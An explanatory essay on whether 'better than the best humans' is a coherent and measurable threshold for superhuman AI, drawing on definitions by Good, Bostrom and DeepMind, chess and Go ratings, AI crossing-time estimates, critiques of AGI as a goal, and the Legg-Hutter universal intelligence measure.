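# Whether the best human performance is a coherent yardstick for superhuman AI

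## What it can mean to exceed the best humans

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superhuman at a task when it performs that task better than any human. Researchers also apply this comparison to systems that can do many things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all of them, though writers differ on which humans they mean. Developers and lawmakers also use the comparison to decide how capable a system may become before it needs stronger safeguards.

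All of this relies on the idea of a human peak, the best performance any human reaches on a task under stated conditions. Researchers disagree about whether it works as a yardstick. Some would keep it, some would stop measuring AI against humans altogether, and others would keep it only if it specified a date, a group of people and a set of permitted tools.

That dispute mixes questions of coherence and usability. The yardstick is coherent if "better than the best humans" names a definite level of ability, and usable if someone can tell when a system has reached that level. A yardstick can be coherent without being usable. The tallest person alive in the year 1000 had a definite height, but nobody will ever find out what it was. A comparison can also be easy to check without specifying which level of human ability it refers to. If a company reports that its model scored 91 on a test where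 "humans" scored 88, anyone can check that 91 is more than 88 and still not know whether the 88 came from the best person, an average person or a team.

### From Good's machine to percentiles

The comparison dates back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* about a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, this means the machine surpasses every person at everything that person does, so it beats the best chess player at chess and the best composer at composing. That is much harder than surpassing one very clever person.

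Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. The argument requires only that the machine be better than people at one activity, designing machines. People mostly do this in teams, which Good's wording leaves out.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The plural "brains" matters because the best brain in physics and the best brain in social skill probably belong to different people. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single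 brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition therefore excludes such groups, but it leaves open whether a machine has to outdo them to become a superintelligence.

Good and Bostrom each gave a single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaced it with a series of levels. The paper grades a system by its percentile, meaning the share of people whose performance it matches or exceeds. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th, and "Virtuoso" (renamed "Exceptional" in a 2025 revision) at the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", is for a system that outperforms 100 percent of humans. A second scale separates narrow systems from general ones, and a general system at the top level is artificial superintelligence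 (ASI). The paper gives AlphaFold as an example of a narrow superhuman system because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists do.

A percentile means nothing without a reference population, the people from whom the best performer is drawn. For their percentile levels, Morris and colleagues chose adults who already have the skill, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. This sensible choice makes the middle levels fairly usable, since testing a few hundred translators gives a reasonable estimate of the 90th percentile of translators. But the top level, "100 percent of humans", depends on the single best person, who was probably not among those few hundred. In practice, testers compare the AI system's score with a human baseline, the human score supplied with the test. Even the highest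 score on record is a sample maximum, the best result among people who took the test, and it usually lies below the best in the reference population.

Morris and colleagues deliberately left other parts of the ladder unspecified. They criticised an earlier definition of AGI for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?", but they left much of the first question open themselves and proposed no benchmark. They expected that a general system would have to pass a very high share of tasks at a given level, though probably not all, and declined to name the share. They also did not decide whether the humans may use tools, but pointed out that a self-driving car should probably compete against a driver with modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists the same gaps, along with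 the lack of any method for establishing how skilled the humans are. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), attempts to supply the measurements, starting from a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the ladder's choice of "narrow or general" is too crude and proposed five degrees of generality.

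### Three readings of "the best humans"

Suppose someone did fix the tasks, the people and the tools. "Better than the best humans" could still mean at least three things.

Exceeding the best humans could mean being better than the best all-round person, the individual whose combined abilities are greatest. This is roughly what people mean in everyday talk about a machine "smarter than Einstein".

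Exceeding the best humans could mean exceeding the per-task peak, which is the best human performance on each task taken separately, so that different people set it on different tasks. Good's definition means this if read literally, and Bostrom's very nearly does. No human has ever performed at this level. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) warns that a machine at least as good as a human at every skill would in practice be far better at many of them, because by the time its weakest skill reached human level, the others would be well past it. The effect should be larger for a machine that must match the best human at each skill, which is a much higher standard.

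Exceeding the best humans could also mean exceeding the collective peak, the best that a group of people working together can achieve on a task. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses different names for the two harder readings. Full AGI is something like all the most capable people wrapped into one, while superintelligence could perform feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can. The collective peak can be very high on slow tasks, but on quick ones it may be no higher than what one person can do. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of a chain store such as Target, which can spend months working out how to deter theft and will probably plan better than one person would. But when somebody grabs a packet of chewing gum, one employee responds, no faster than any individual would.

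The gap between the best all-round person and the best human performance on each task depends on how much talents cluster in the same people. If the best mathematician were also the best novelist and the best negotiator, there would be no gap. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, but nobody thinks the tendency is nearly strong enough to make one person the best at everything.

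Using the best human performance on each task as a yardstick assumes that performances can be ranked from worse to better. In chess they more or less can. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) raises the case of non-zero-sum games, such as a negotiation where both sides can come out ahead. It isn't obvious what superhuman play would be there. The paper's definition partly relies on human experts to judge that the machine's strategy is not below average. Such tasks may have no single best performance to use as a yardstick.

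Writers who use these terms often know this but don't pursue it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, raises the question "And compared to which humans?" but treats a detailed discussion as out of scope and takes AGI to mean roughly the median human level.

### Coders and writers

A small worked example puts numbers on the three readings. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe a toy economy with six coders and six writers. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing. Each writer scores 1 and 9. Work requires both skills, and the model combines them into one number, overall competence, with the harmonic mean:

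competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

For a coder working alone, the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A writer gets the same. An ordinary average would have given 5. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower score, and a brilliant program is not very useful if nobody can understand it from its manual.

If an AI system with equal scores on both skills is added to this economy, its competence equals that score. Once the score passes 1.8, the system is better overall than any single person in the economy, although its coding score is still only a fifth of a coder's.

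The AI needs a higher score to beat a balanced team. The model averages the members' skills before combining them, so a team of half coders and half writers has 5 in coding, 5 in writing, and a competence of 5. To beat the best specialist on each task, the AI has to score above 9, at which point Imas and colleagues call it "supercompetent". The score at which an AI "exceeds the best humans" in this economy is therefore 1.8, 5 or 9, depending on which humans it is compared with.

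The order of these levels depends on the model's assumptions. A team scores 5 because the model averages skills, as though each member spent half the day on coding and half on writing. A sensible team would divide the work by skill. If it lost nothing in coordination, it would score 9 on both tasks, and the collective peak would equal the per-task peak. The rule for combining the two skills also matters. The table gives the score that an evenly skilled AI would have to pass under four rules.

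| How the two skills combine | Best single person | Balanced team, skills averaged | Balanced team, tasks divided | Best specialist on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weaker skill counts | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary average | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Only the stronger skill counts | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

In the bottom row, a lone specialist outranks the averaged team. Real AI systems are also unevenly skilled, which can change the order in another way. A system that scores 100 at coding and 8 at writing has a harmonic mean of about 14.8, which beats even the team that divides its tasks. It has passed the collective peak but not the per-task peak, because all six writers still write better than it does.

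An AI system's overall score can depend heavily on how its abilities are averaged. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, tests a range of mental abilities separately, and combines the results into a score, with 100 percent meaning AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 58 percent by ordinary averaging. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recombined the same ability scores across a range of averaging rules, including stricter ones that give weak abilities more weight, and GPT-5's score fell to 24 percent.

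The toy economy also shows that the collective peak may be hard to use as a yardstick, because picking the top scorers on individual tests can leave out people who would raise the group's output. Imas and colleagues add two coordinators, who score 1 at coding and 1 at writing and would come last on any test taken alone, but who are good at helping others work together. Adding them raises total output from 165.3 units to 182.0, more than eight units for each coordinator, while a coordinator working alone would produce fewer than three.

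### Two forecasts, two bars

Dates for AI milestones depend heavily on which of these levels a forecaster has in mind. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports an estimate that Legg, who co-wrote both the percentile ladder and the toy economy, gave in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Minimal AGI is a modest bar, since it only has to handle the cognitive tasks that most people can typically perform.

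The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, gives a much later date. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison uses human performance in 2025, and the AI may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, expect it in 2047.

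The two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, though they appear to when shortened to "AGI by 2028" and "AGI in 2050". A system could do everything an ordinary person does at a desk and still lose to a good tax lawyer. It could even beat nine in ten tax lawyers and fail the survey's bar because it was mediocre at some other occupation. Even people who have defined the bar carefully find it hard to keep consistent. A footnote in the same survey report describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but one professional in ten performs at or above the 90th percentile, while only one person or a handful performs at the very top.

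Still, the bars can't explain the whole gap, because the forecasters differ too. Ideally, the same people would forecast both milestones, and Legg has come close to doing that. In the interview that The Decoder covered, he expected "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI is not the survey's milestone (it has no cost limit, for example), but it requires at least the same quality. If Legg's spacing is any guide, raising the bar accounts for a few of the twenty-odd years, and most of the rest is probably disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

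The panel may have underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median answers were between three and four hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

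## The case for the human peak as a threshold

Forecasts would be easier to compare if they all used the same threshold, and the human peak is a natural candidate. Its supporters make four main arguments. First, machines have already indisputably passed the peak in chess and Go. Second, no human can do the work above the peak, so people would have to check and correct a system differently. Third, some outcomes depend on a handful of top experts, and a machine that could replace them would change what is possible. Finally, the peak is the highest level known to be attainable, and using it requires no theory of intelligence. These arguments all favour measuring AI against very capable people, but they don't all support the same threshold.

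### Chess and Go

The argument from games is that machines went from losing to the best chess and Go players to beating them almost every time, and that the gap is now too wide for the choice of champion, or of year, to matter. If both claims are true, the best human performance is a coherent and usable yardstick, at least in these two games.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For a player who is d points ahead, with a draw counting as half a win, the formula is:

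expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are only 12 points behind, so Carlsen should score about 52 percent against either. His highest rating, 2882 in May 2014, is also the human record. The human peak in chess therefore depends on the date chosen, but these two peaks differ by only 78 points.

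The chess program Stockfish is far above that whole range. Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* gives it an estimated rating of 3653 as of June 2026, and Stockfish's developers have since released a version that gained up to 44 points in tests against its predecessor. A rating of 3653 is 849 points above Carlsen's, so he should score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, or a little over one at his 2014 rating.

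These predictions are rough, because engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines. Stefan Pohl (2026), who runs long test matches between engines, rates the newest Stockfish at 3905 but calls the points "Celo", for computer Elo, because no realistic rating on the human scale exists at that strength. A time handicap gives a more direct sense of the gap. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that their program, on an ordinary modern processor, could play the human champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or 3.6 seconds for every hour.

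The point at which chess programs overtook the best human was much harder to see. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't establish who is stronger overall. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay that treats chess as a clear case of superhuman AI, puts Deep Blue's rating at about 2850, close to Kasparov's best of 2851. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, higher than any human rating before or since. So for about nine years, people could reasonably disagree about whether the world's best chess player was a machine.

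The period of doubt was shorter in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that this alone doesn't show that AlphaGo was better overall. But in October 2017 a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. By the Elo formula this is a lead of about 363 points, so the new version would have been the favourite against Ke Jie as long as the old one could win more than 11 percent of its games against him, which is easy to believe after the match in May.

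### When nobody can check the work

As long as somebody is better than the system at a task, that person can check its work by doing the task independently, and correct it. No such person exists once the system passes the human peak. Supporters of the yardstick conclude that oversight changes in kind at that point, because people can no longer compare the system's answer with a better one and have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how its earlier answers turned out.

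How much changes depends on how far above people the system is. *Superintelligent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI safety, gives a scale for comparing a system with all humans in one domain. A par-human system performs about as well as most people. A weakly superhuman one is better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman one is better than everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs as well as possible.

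A more detailed version of the scale measures ability relative to whoever is facing the system, such as its operators. The table lists the levels, with examples from board games.

| Level | Meaning | Example | What the person facing it should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | It can do nothing that the person can't | Chess programs against a master, 1966 | No surprising tactics |
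| Infrahuman | It is weaker overall but has some surprising moves | Chess programs against a master, 1986 | Surprising tactics, but an unsurprising result |
| Par-human | It wins some and loses some | A home computer against a strong amateur at chess, 1991 | No guarantee of winning |
| High-human | It matches exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 | It will probably see the strategies that a person sees |
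| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess, 2006 | Moves that the person can't predict |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves it | Chess, around 2016 | It will see every opportunity that a person sees |
| Strongly superhuman | It is far better, sometimes for reasons people don't understand | Go, 2017 (first signs) | It may win even from a much worse position |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Draughts, 2007 | No opponent, however clever, can improve on its play |

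Systems don't always pass these levels in order. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play there isn't superhuman. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it has odd weak spots and sometimes plays a move that a master can see is wrong.

Efficiency matters most for oversight. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* illustrates it with estimates of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but nobody should expect to predict that its estimate will be 10 percent too high, because the system could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself. Similarly, short-term prices in heavily traded markets are often wrong, but an investor usually can't tell in which direction.

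Chess engines became efficient, meaning that even the best humans had nothing to add to their play, about ten years after they became superhuman. Around 2006 the best engines could beat anyone, but teams of a human and a computer could still do better than a computer alone, and they only started to lose that advantage around 2016. Humans could therefore still correct the machine for about a decade after they could no longer match it, which counts against the claim that oversight changes in kind exactly at the human peak. Supporters could move the threshold up to efficiency and keep the yardstick, since efficiency is also defined by comparison with the best humans.

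Checking can also fail well below the peak. A club player can't do a grandmaster's analysis, and most people who ask an AI system about their taxes don't have an excellent tax lawyer available. They could in principle hire one, but above the peak there is nobody to hire. But checking is often much easier than doing, as when a weak chess player confirms a checkmate they would never have found. For tasks like that, passing the human peak may change little about oversight. The argument is strongest for tasks where only someone equally good can judge the result.

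### Scarce experts

Some outcomes, such as a new drug or a new weapon, may depend on work that very few people can do. Those people have limited time, and some will refuse to do dangerous work, but a developer could run many copies of an AI system with the same skill. On this argument, a system that replaces average workers mostly makes existing work cheaper, while one that replaces top experts makes new things possible. Some AI safety policies rely on similar reasoning.

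AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives some evidence that top people are hard to replace. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. This isn't quite enough for the argument, because if research output simply adds up, a laboratory can replace one top researcher with ten ordinary ones, and the shortage of top researchers only raises its costs.

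The argument depends on tasks where extra people can't make up for missing skill. A better example from AI Impacts is the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. In one year, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. A thousand people who each score zero working separately still have a total of zero. It isn't clear how common such gaps are, or how much they reflect general ability rather than training.

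Even where more people can't make up for a lack of skill, the level that matters may be below the peak. Suppose only two hundred people in the world could do some piece of work. An AI system ends the shortage once it is as good as the least skilled of them, however much better the best one is. So the scarcity argument supports a threshold at the level of top experts, which is also easier to measure.

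### A level somebody has reached

A threshold is of little use if nobody knows where it is or whether anything could reach it. The human peak avoids both problems. If someone has written a proof or won a tournament, that level of performance is possible, and a record of the achievement is enough to locate it. Most alternatives have one of these problems. AI Impacts notes that there is no general measure of ability that is meaningful across all possible minds, so nobody can define a threshold on such a scale. Using the best possible performance requires knowing what that is, and for chess nobody does.

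Draughts (checkers) is an exception. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer "weakly solved" the game in 2007, meaning they found a way for either side to guarantee at least a draw from the starting position. A draughts program can therefore be measured against perfect play, without reference to people. Very few tasks outside simple games have a known optimum.

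This argument becomes somewhat weaker once a machine passes the human peak, because the machine's level is then the highest known to be attainable. In chess, engines have been stronger than the best humans since about 2006, and they are still improving. The best human rating can be used to date when engines passed humans, but not to estimate how much further a system can improve.

### Years from beginner to champion

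The choice between the human peak and some lower human level matters more the longer AI takes to get from one to the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is very small compared with the whole range of possible minds, since all human brains have nearly the same design. If so, AI might cross the human range within months, and the choice would hardly matter. If the crossing takes decades, the choice can change the date of "superhuman AI" by decades.

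AI Impacts, a research group, has estimated how long AI took to cross the range of human performance in several fields. The table shows its estimates for chess, Go and draughts, along with figures for the video game StarCraft from Korzekwa (2020) and for an eye disease from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018).

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
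| Chess | Beginner level, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Above beginner level before 1987 | Victory over the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| Draughts | Roughly beginner level, about 1956 | Six draws with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner level, 1998 | Victory over a strong professional, 2018 | 20 to 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert level, 1996 | Level with eye specialists, 2016 | 20 by these dates; Johnson gives about 10 |

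Chess shows how much the choice of human can matter. Programs rose from a rating of about 800 to 2902 in 49 years, an average of 43 points a year. At a steady pace they would have passed an average player (1500) in about 1973, a professional (2200) in about 1990 and the best human in about 2005. Using the professional instead of the champion as the threshold therefore moves the date by about fifteen years. The choice of champion hardly affects it, since the 78-point difference between Carlsen's rating in 2014 and today is equal to less than two years of progress.

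AI can cross the last part of the human range much faster than the rest. Go programs took decades to get past amateurs, but as Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out, they then went from never having won a professional game to beating Lee Sedol in six months. On the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player. Outside games, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs that name objects in photographs took three years to get from untrained to trained human level. In cases like these, setting the threshold at the champion instead of an ordinary professional, or at a trained person instead of an untrained one, changes the date when AI passes it by a few years at most.

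The long crossings may also exaggerate the range of human ability. In Go, the range runs from people who have just learned the rules to people who have studied the game since childhood, so much of it reflects practice. The range would be narrower among people with equal training, and a machine would probably cross it faster. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may differ from board games for this reason. Most of these crossings also began decades ago on very slow computers, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly current AI systems move through the human range.

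### Tasks without a winner

The obvious objection is that most of this evidence comes from games, which, unlike most work, have fixed rules and a winner.

A match result doesn't always settle who is better. The StarCraft crossing ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar beating MaNa, a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so it doesn't show that the program had reached the human peak. As Korzekwa notes, the comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a human can. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games against Marion Tinsley in 1994 before Tinsley, who had lost only five games between 1950 and 1992, withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Presumably one of them was stronger in 1994, but nobody can now find out which.

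Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, produces no winner. Tests of diagnosis instead give two scores: sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes the examiner catches, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes the examiner correctly clears. Johnson takes the average of 14 eye specialists as expert level, with 82 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. A program from 1996 scored 88.4 and 83.5 percent, so it caught more disease than the specialists but raised many more false alarms. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5 and 93.4 percent at one setting. Johnson describes this as slightly superhuman, though its specificity was a little below the specialists' average. Whether it was better overall depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm.

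The results also vary between programs and patients. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most did no better than human graders. A comparison of seven products doesn't set a limit on what AI can do. But it shows that one strong result can't establish that AI in general has passed the specialists.

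Another problem is that these tests usually treat the combined opinion of several experts as the correct diagnosis. A program that spotted something the whole panel had missed would lose marks for it. Such a test can show that a program is better than individual specialists, but not that it is better than the panel.

Chess and Go are clear cases because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and the machines are now very far ahead. Some tasks outside games can also be scored without relying on opinion. Laboratories can measure the shape of a protein, so AlphaFold can be proved right where every expert was wrong. The argument from chess and Go holds up fairly well for work like this, but it is much weaker for tasks such as medical diagnosis or legal advice, where the answer key often comes from the same experts that the system is supposed to surpass.

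## The case against measuring AI by humans at all

Chess is the clearest case for the human yardstick, but critics also use it against the yardstick. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, just much better than other people, who are bad at it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing critic of the idea of AGI, is one of the paper's four authors.

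### Good at chess, for a human

When people call human intelligence general, some mean that an ordinary educated person can do many different things, such as planning, handling small objects and thinking abstractly. Others mean that humans can learn any trade, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both definitions are circular, because the standard of generality is based on what humans do, so humans automatically meet it.

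In their view, evolution specialised people for tasks that mattered to survival. That is why people find walking easy and chess hard, while computers mastered chess before walking, a pattern AI researchers call Moravec's paradox. Carlsen is about as good at chess as a human can become, yet writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. LeCun says in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough memory for it.

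If humans are this specialised, human baselines restrict what researchers test, because a tester who needs a human score can only set tasks that humans can do. For example, many animals navigate by echolocation far better than any person could, but a test built around human scores would leave echolocation out.

The Carlsen argument works well against treating humans as a model of generality, but less well against using the best human performance as a yardstick. Carlsen's record rating is a definite level of skill, whether or not it is impressive. The claim that people are bad at chess also relies on comparing the best human with the best machines, which is what the yardstick is for. "Objectively good" might mean close to perfect play, but Stockfish may fall short of that standard too.

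### Whether a brain can learn anything

Goldfeder and colleagues also discuss a reply from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. They say the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well at every computable task, which no brain does. A general intelligence only has to be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and they think the human brain can do that. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

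Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention. With these limits, people can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and they feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

People can do only a tiny fraction of possible tasks, but the same is true of any computer. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no based on 100 yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in 2^100 ways, which is more than 10^30, and every way of assigning an answer to each combination is a different task. In nearly all of these tasks the answers follow no pattern, so the only way to do them is to store the answer for every combination, which no machine could do. Since people and machines can both do almost none of these tasks, the tiny fraction doesn't show that people are a poor standard for machines.

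Hassabis's reply doesn't rescue the yardstick either, because nobody can work out the human peak from what a brain could learn with unlimited time.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). SAI can adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They argue that testing skills one by one would never end, because there is no limit to the number of possible skills. They also expect specialised systems to beat systems built to do everything, so SAI doesn't have to master all human tasks at once.

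The definition still refers to humans. This isn't quite a contradiction, because Goldfeder and colleagues object to human ability as the goal but accept human scores as a reference point early in development. But the definition again doesn't specify whether "humans" means the best, the average or a team. Checking whether a system qualifies would also require human scores on an endless list of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because it would mean testing against an ever-growing set of tasks.

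Learning speed might work as a measure without the comparison to humans, but it needs a target skill level. How long a system takes to learn chess depends on how well it has to play, and the obvious targets, such as "as well as a grandmaster", are human levels. The measure also needs a unit, because a program that plays millions of games against itself in an afternoon learns fast by the clock but slowly by the number of games. Finally, it needs a rule about what counts as new, because a system that has read thousands of chess books has a head start.

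A tester could solve these problems and get a usable measurement by inventing a game, fixing a target score and counting how many practice games each system needs. But a threshold also needs a number, such as "fewer than 50 practice games", and Goldfeder and colleagues don't propose one or say which tasks are useful enough to count. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggests a similar test that does have a cut-off, but the cut-off is again human performance. Under his test, an AI is smarter than a person if it deals with completely new problems better than humans do.

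### Every computable task at once

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale on which humans have no special place. They treat each task as an environment, a program that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

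An agent's universal intelligence is its total reward across all such environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit description about one in a million.

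The weights give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations. After seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, most people predict 10. A more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next, but Legg and Hutter regard the simpler guess as the intelligent one.

Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it only plays chess. A simple program that tracks which actions have earned rewards, and mostly repeats them, would score higher. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score, but they suspected the score might not be very high because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

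Nobody can compute these scores, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can work out K. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, later tried to estimate the score by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated programs.

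Goldfeder and colleagues object instead that no system with finite resources could do well at every computable task. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. But the theorem weights all problems equally, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure. A scale can also be useful even if no system can reach the top.

A bigger problem is that K depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of even 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the right choice of language can bring any computable strategy arbitrarily close to the maximum score. For example, an agent that always presses the left button scores close to the maximum in a language whose shortest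 programs describe worlds where pressing any other button ends all rewards forever. Another choice of language can bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter put at the top of the scale, arbitrarily close to the minimum.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. A cut-off on this scale, say 0.7, would therefore be arbitrary even if someone could compute the scores. There is no reason to think anything important happens at 0.7, and the same agent could pass in one language and fail in another.

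Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think every overall scale has this problem. They call human-level intelligence a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard, and they doubt that anyone can weight all possible goals and environments without being arbitrary.

But weights only matter when a system is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. A system that beat every human at every task would come out ahead under any weights, and a comparison on a single task needs no weights. This objection is therefore weaker against the per-task peak than against an overall "human level" or the Legg-Hutter score.

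### Difficulty instead of rank

Another approach is to measure a question's difficulty without looking at who gets it right, and to define a system's ability as the level of difficulty it can handle. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, describes an early example, the C-test, which he and a colleague published in 1998. It asks for the next letter in a sequence, and the difficulty of each sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The test excludes questions with two good answers, such as a, b, b, c, c, where the next letter could be c (if the rule is one a, two b's, three c's) or d (if the rule is one a, then two of each later letter).

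*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) covers far more than letter sequences. It introduces 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, and uses GPT-4o to rate more than 16,000 test questions on each. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40, but the 4.3 would stay the same.

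Zhou and colleagues call these scales absolute, and a model's score doesn't depend on how other models do. But it does depend on people, because the levels are based on how few people can answer a question. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level 3 if a tester would need about 1,000 people to be almost sure of including one who could answer it, and at level 4 if the tester would need 10,000. The unit is therefore a kind of human rank. The scales are supposed to have no upper limit, but level 10 would take ten billion people, which is more than are alive. A question that no human can answer has no level under this rule, and a test of superhuman AI needs such questions.

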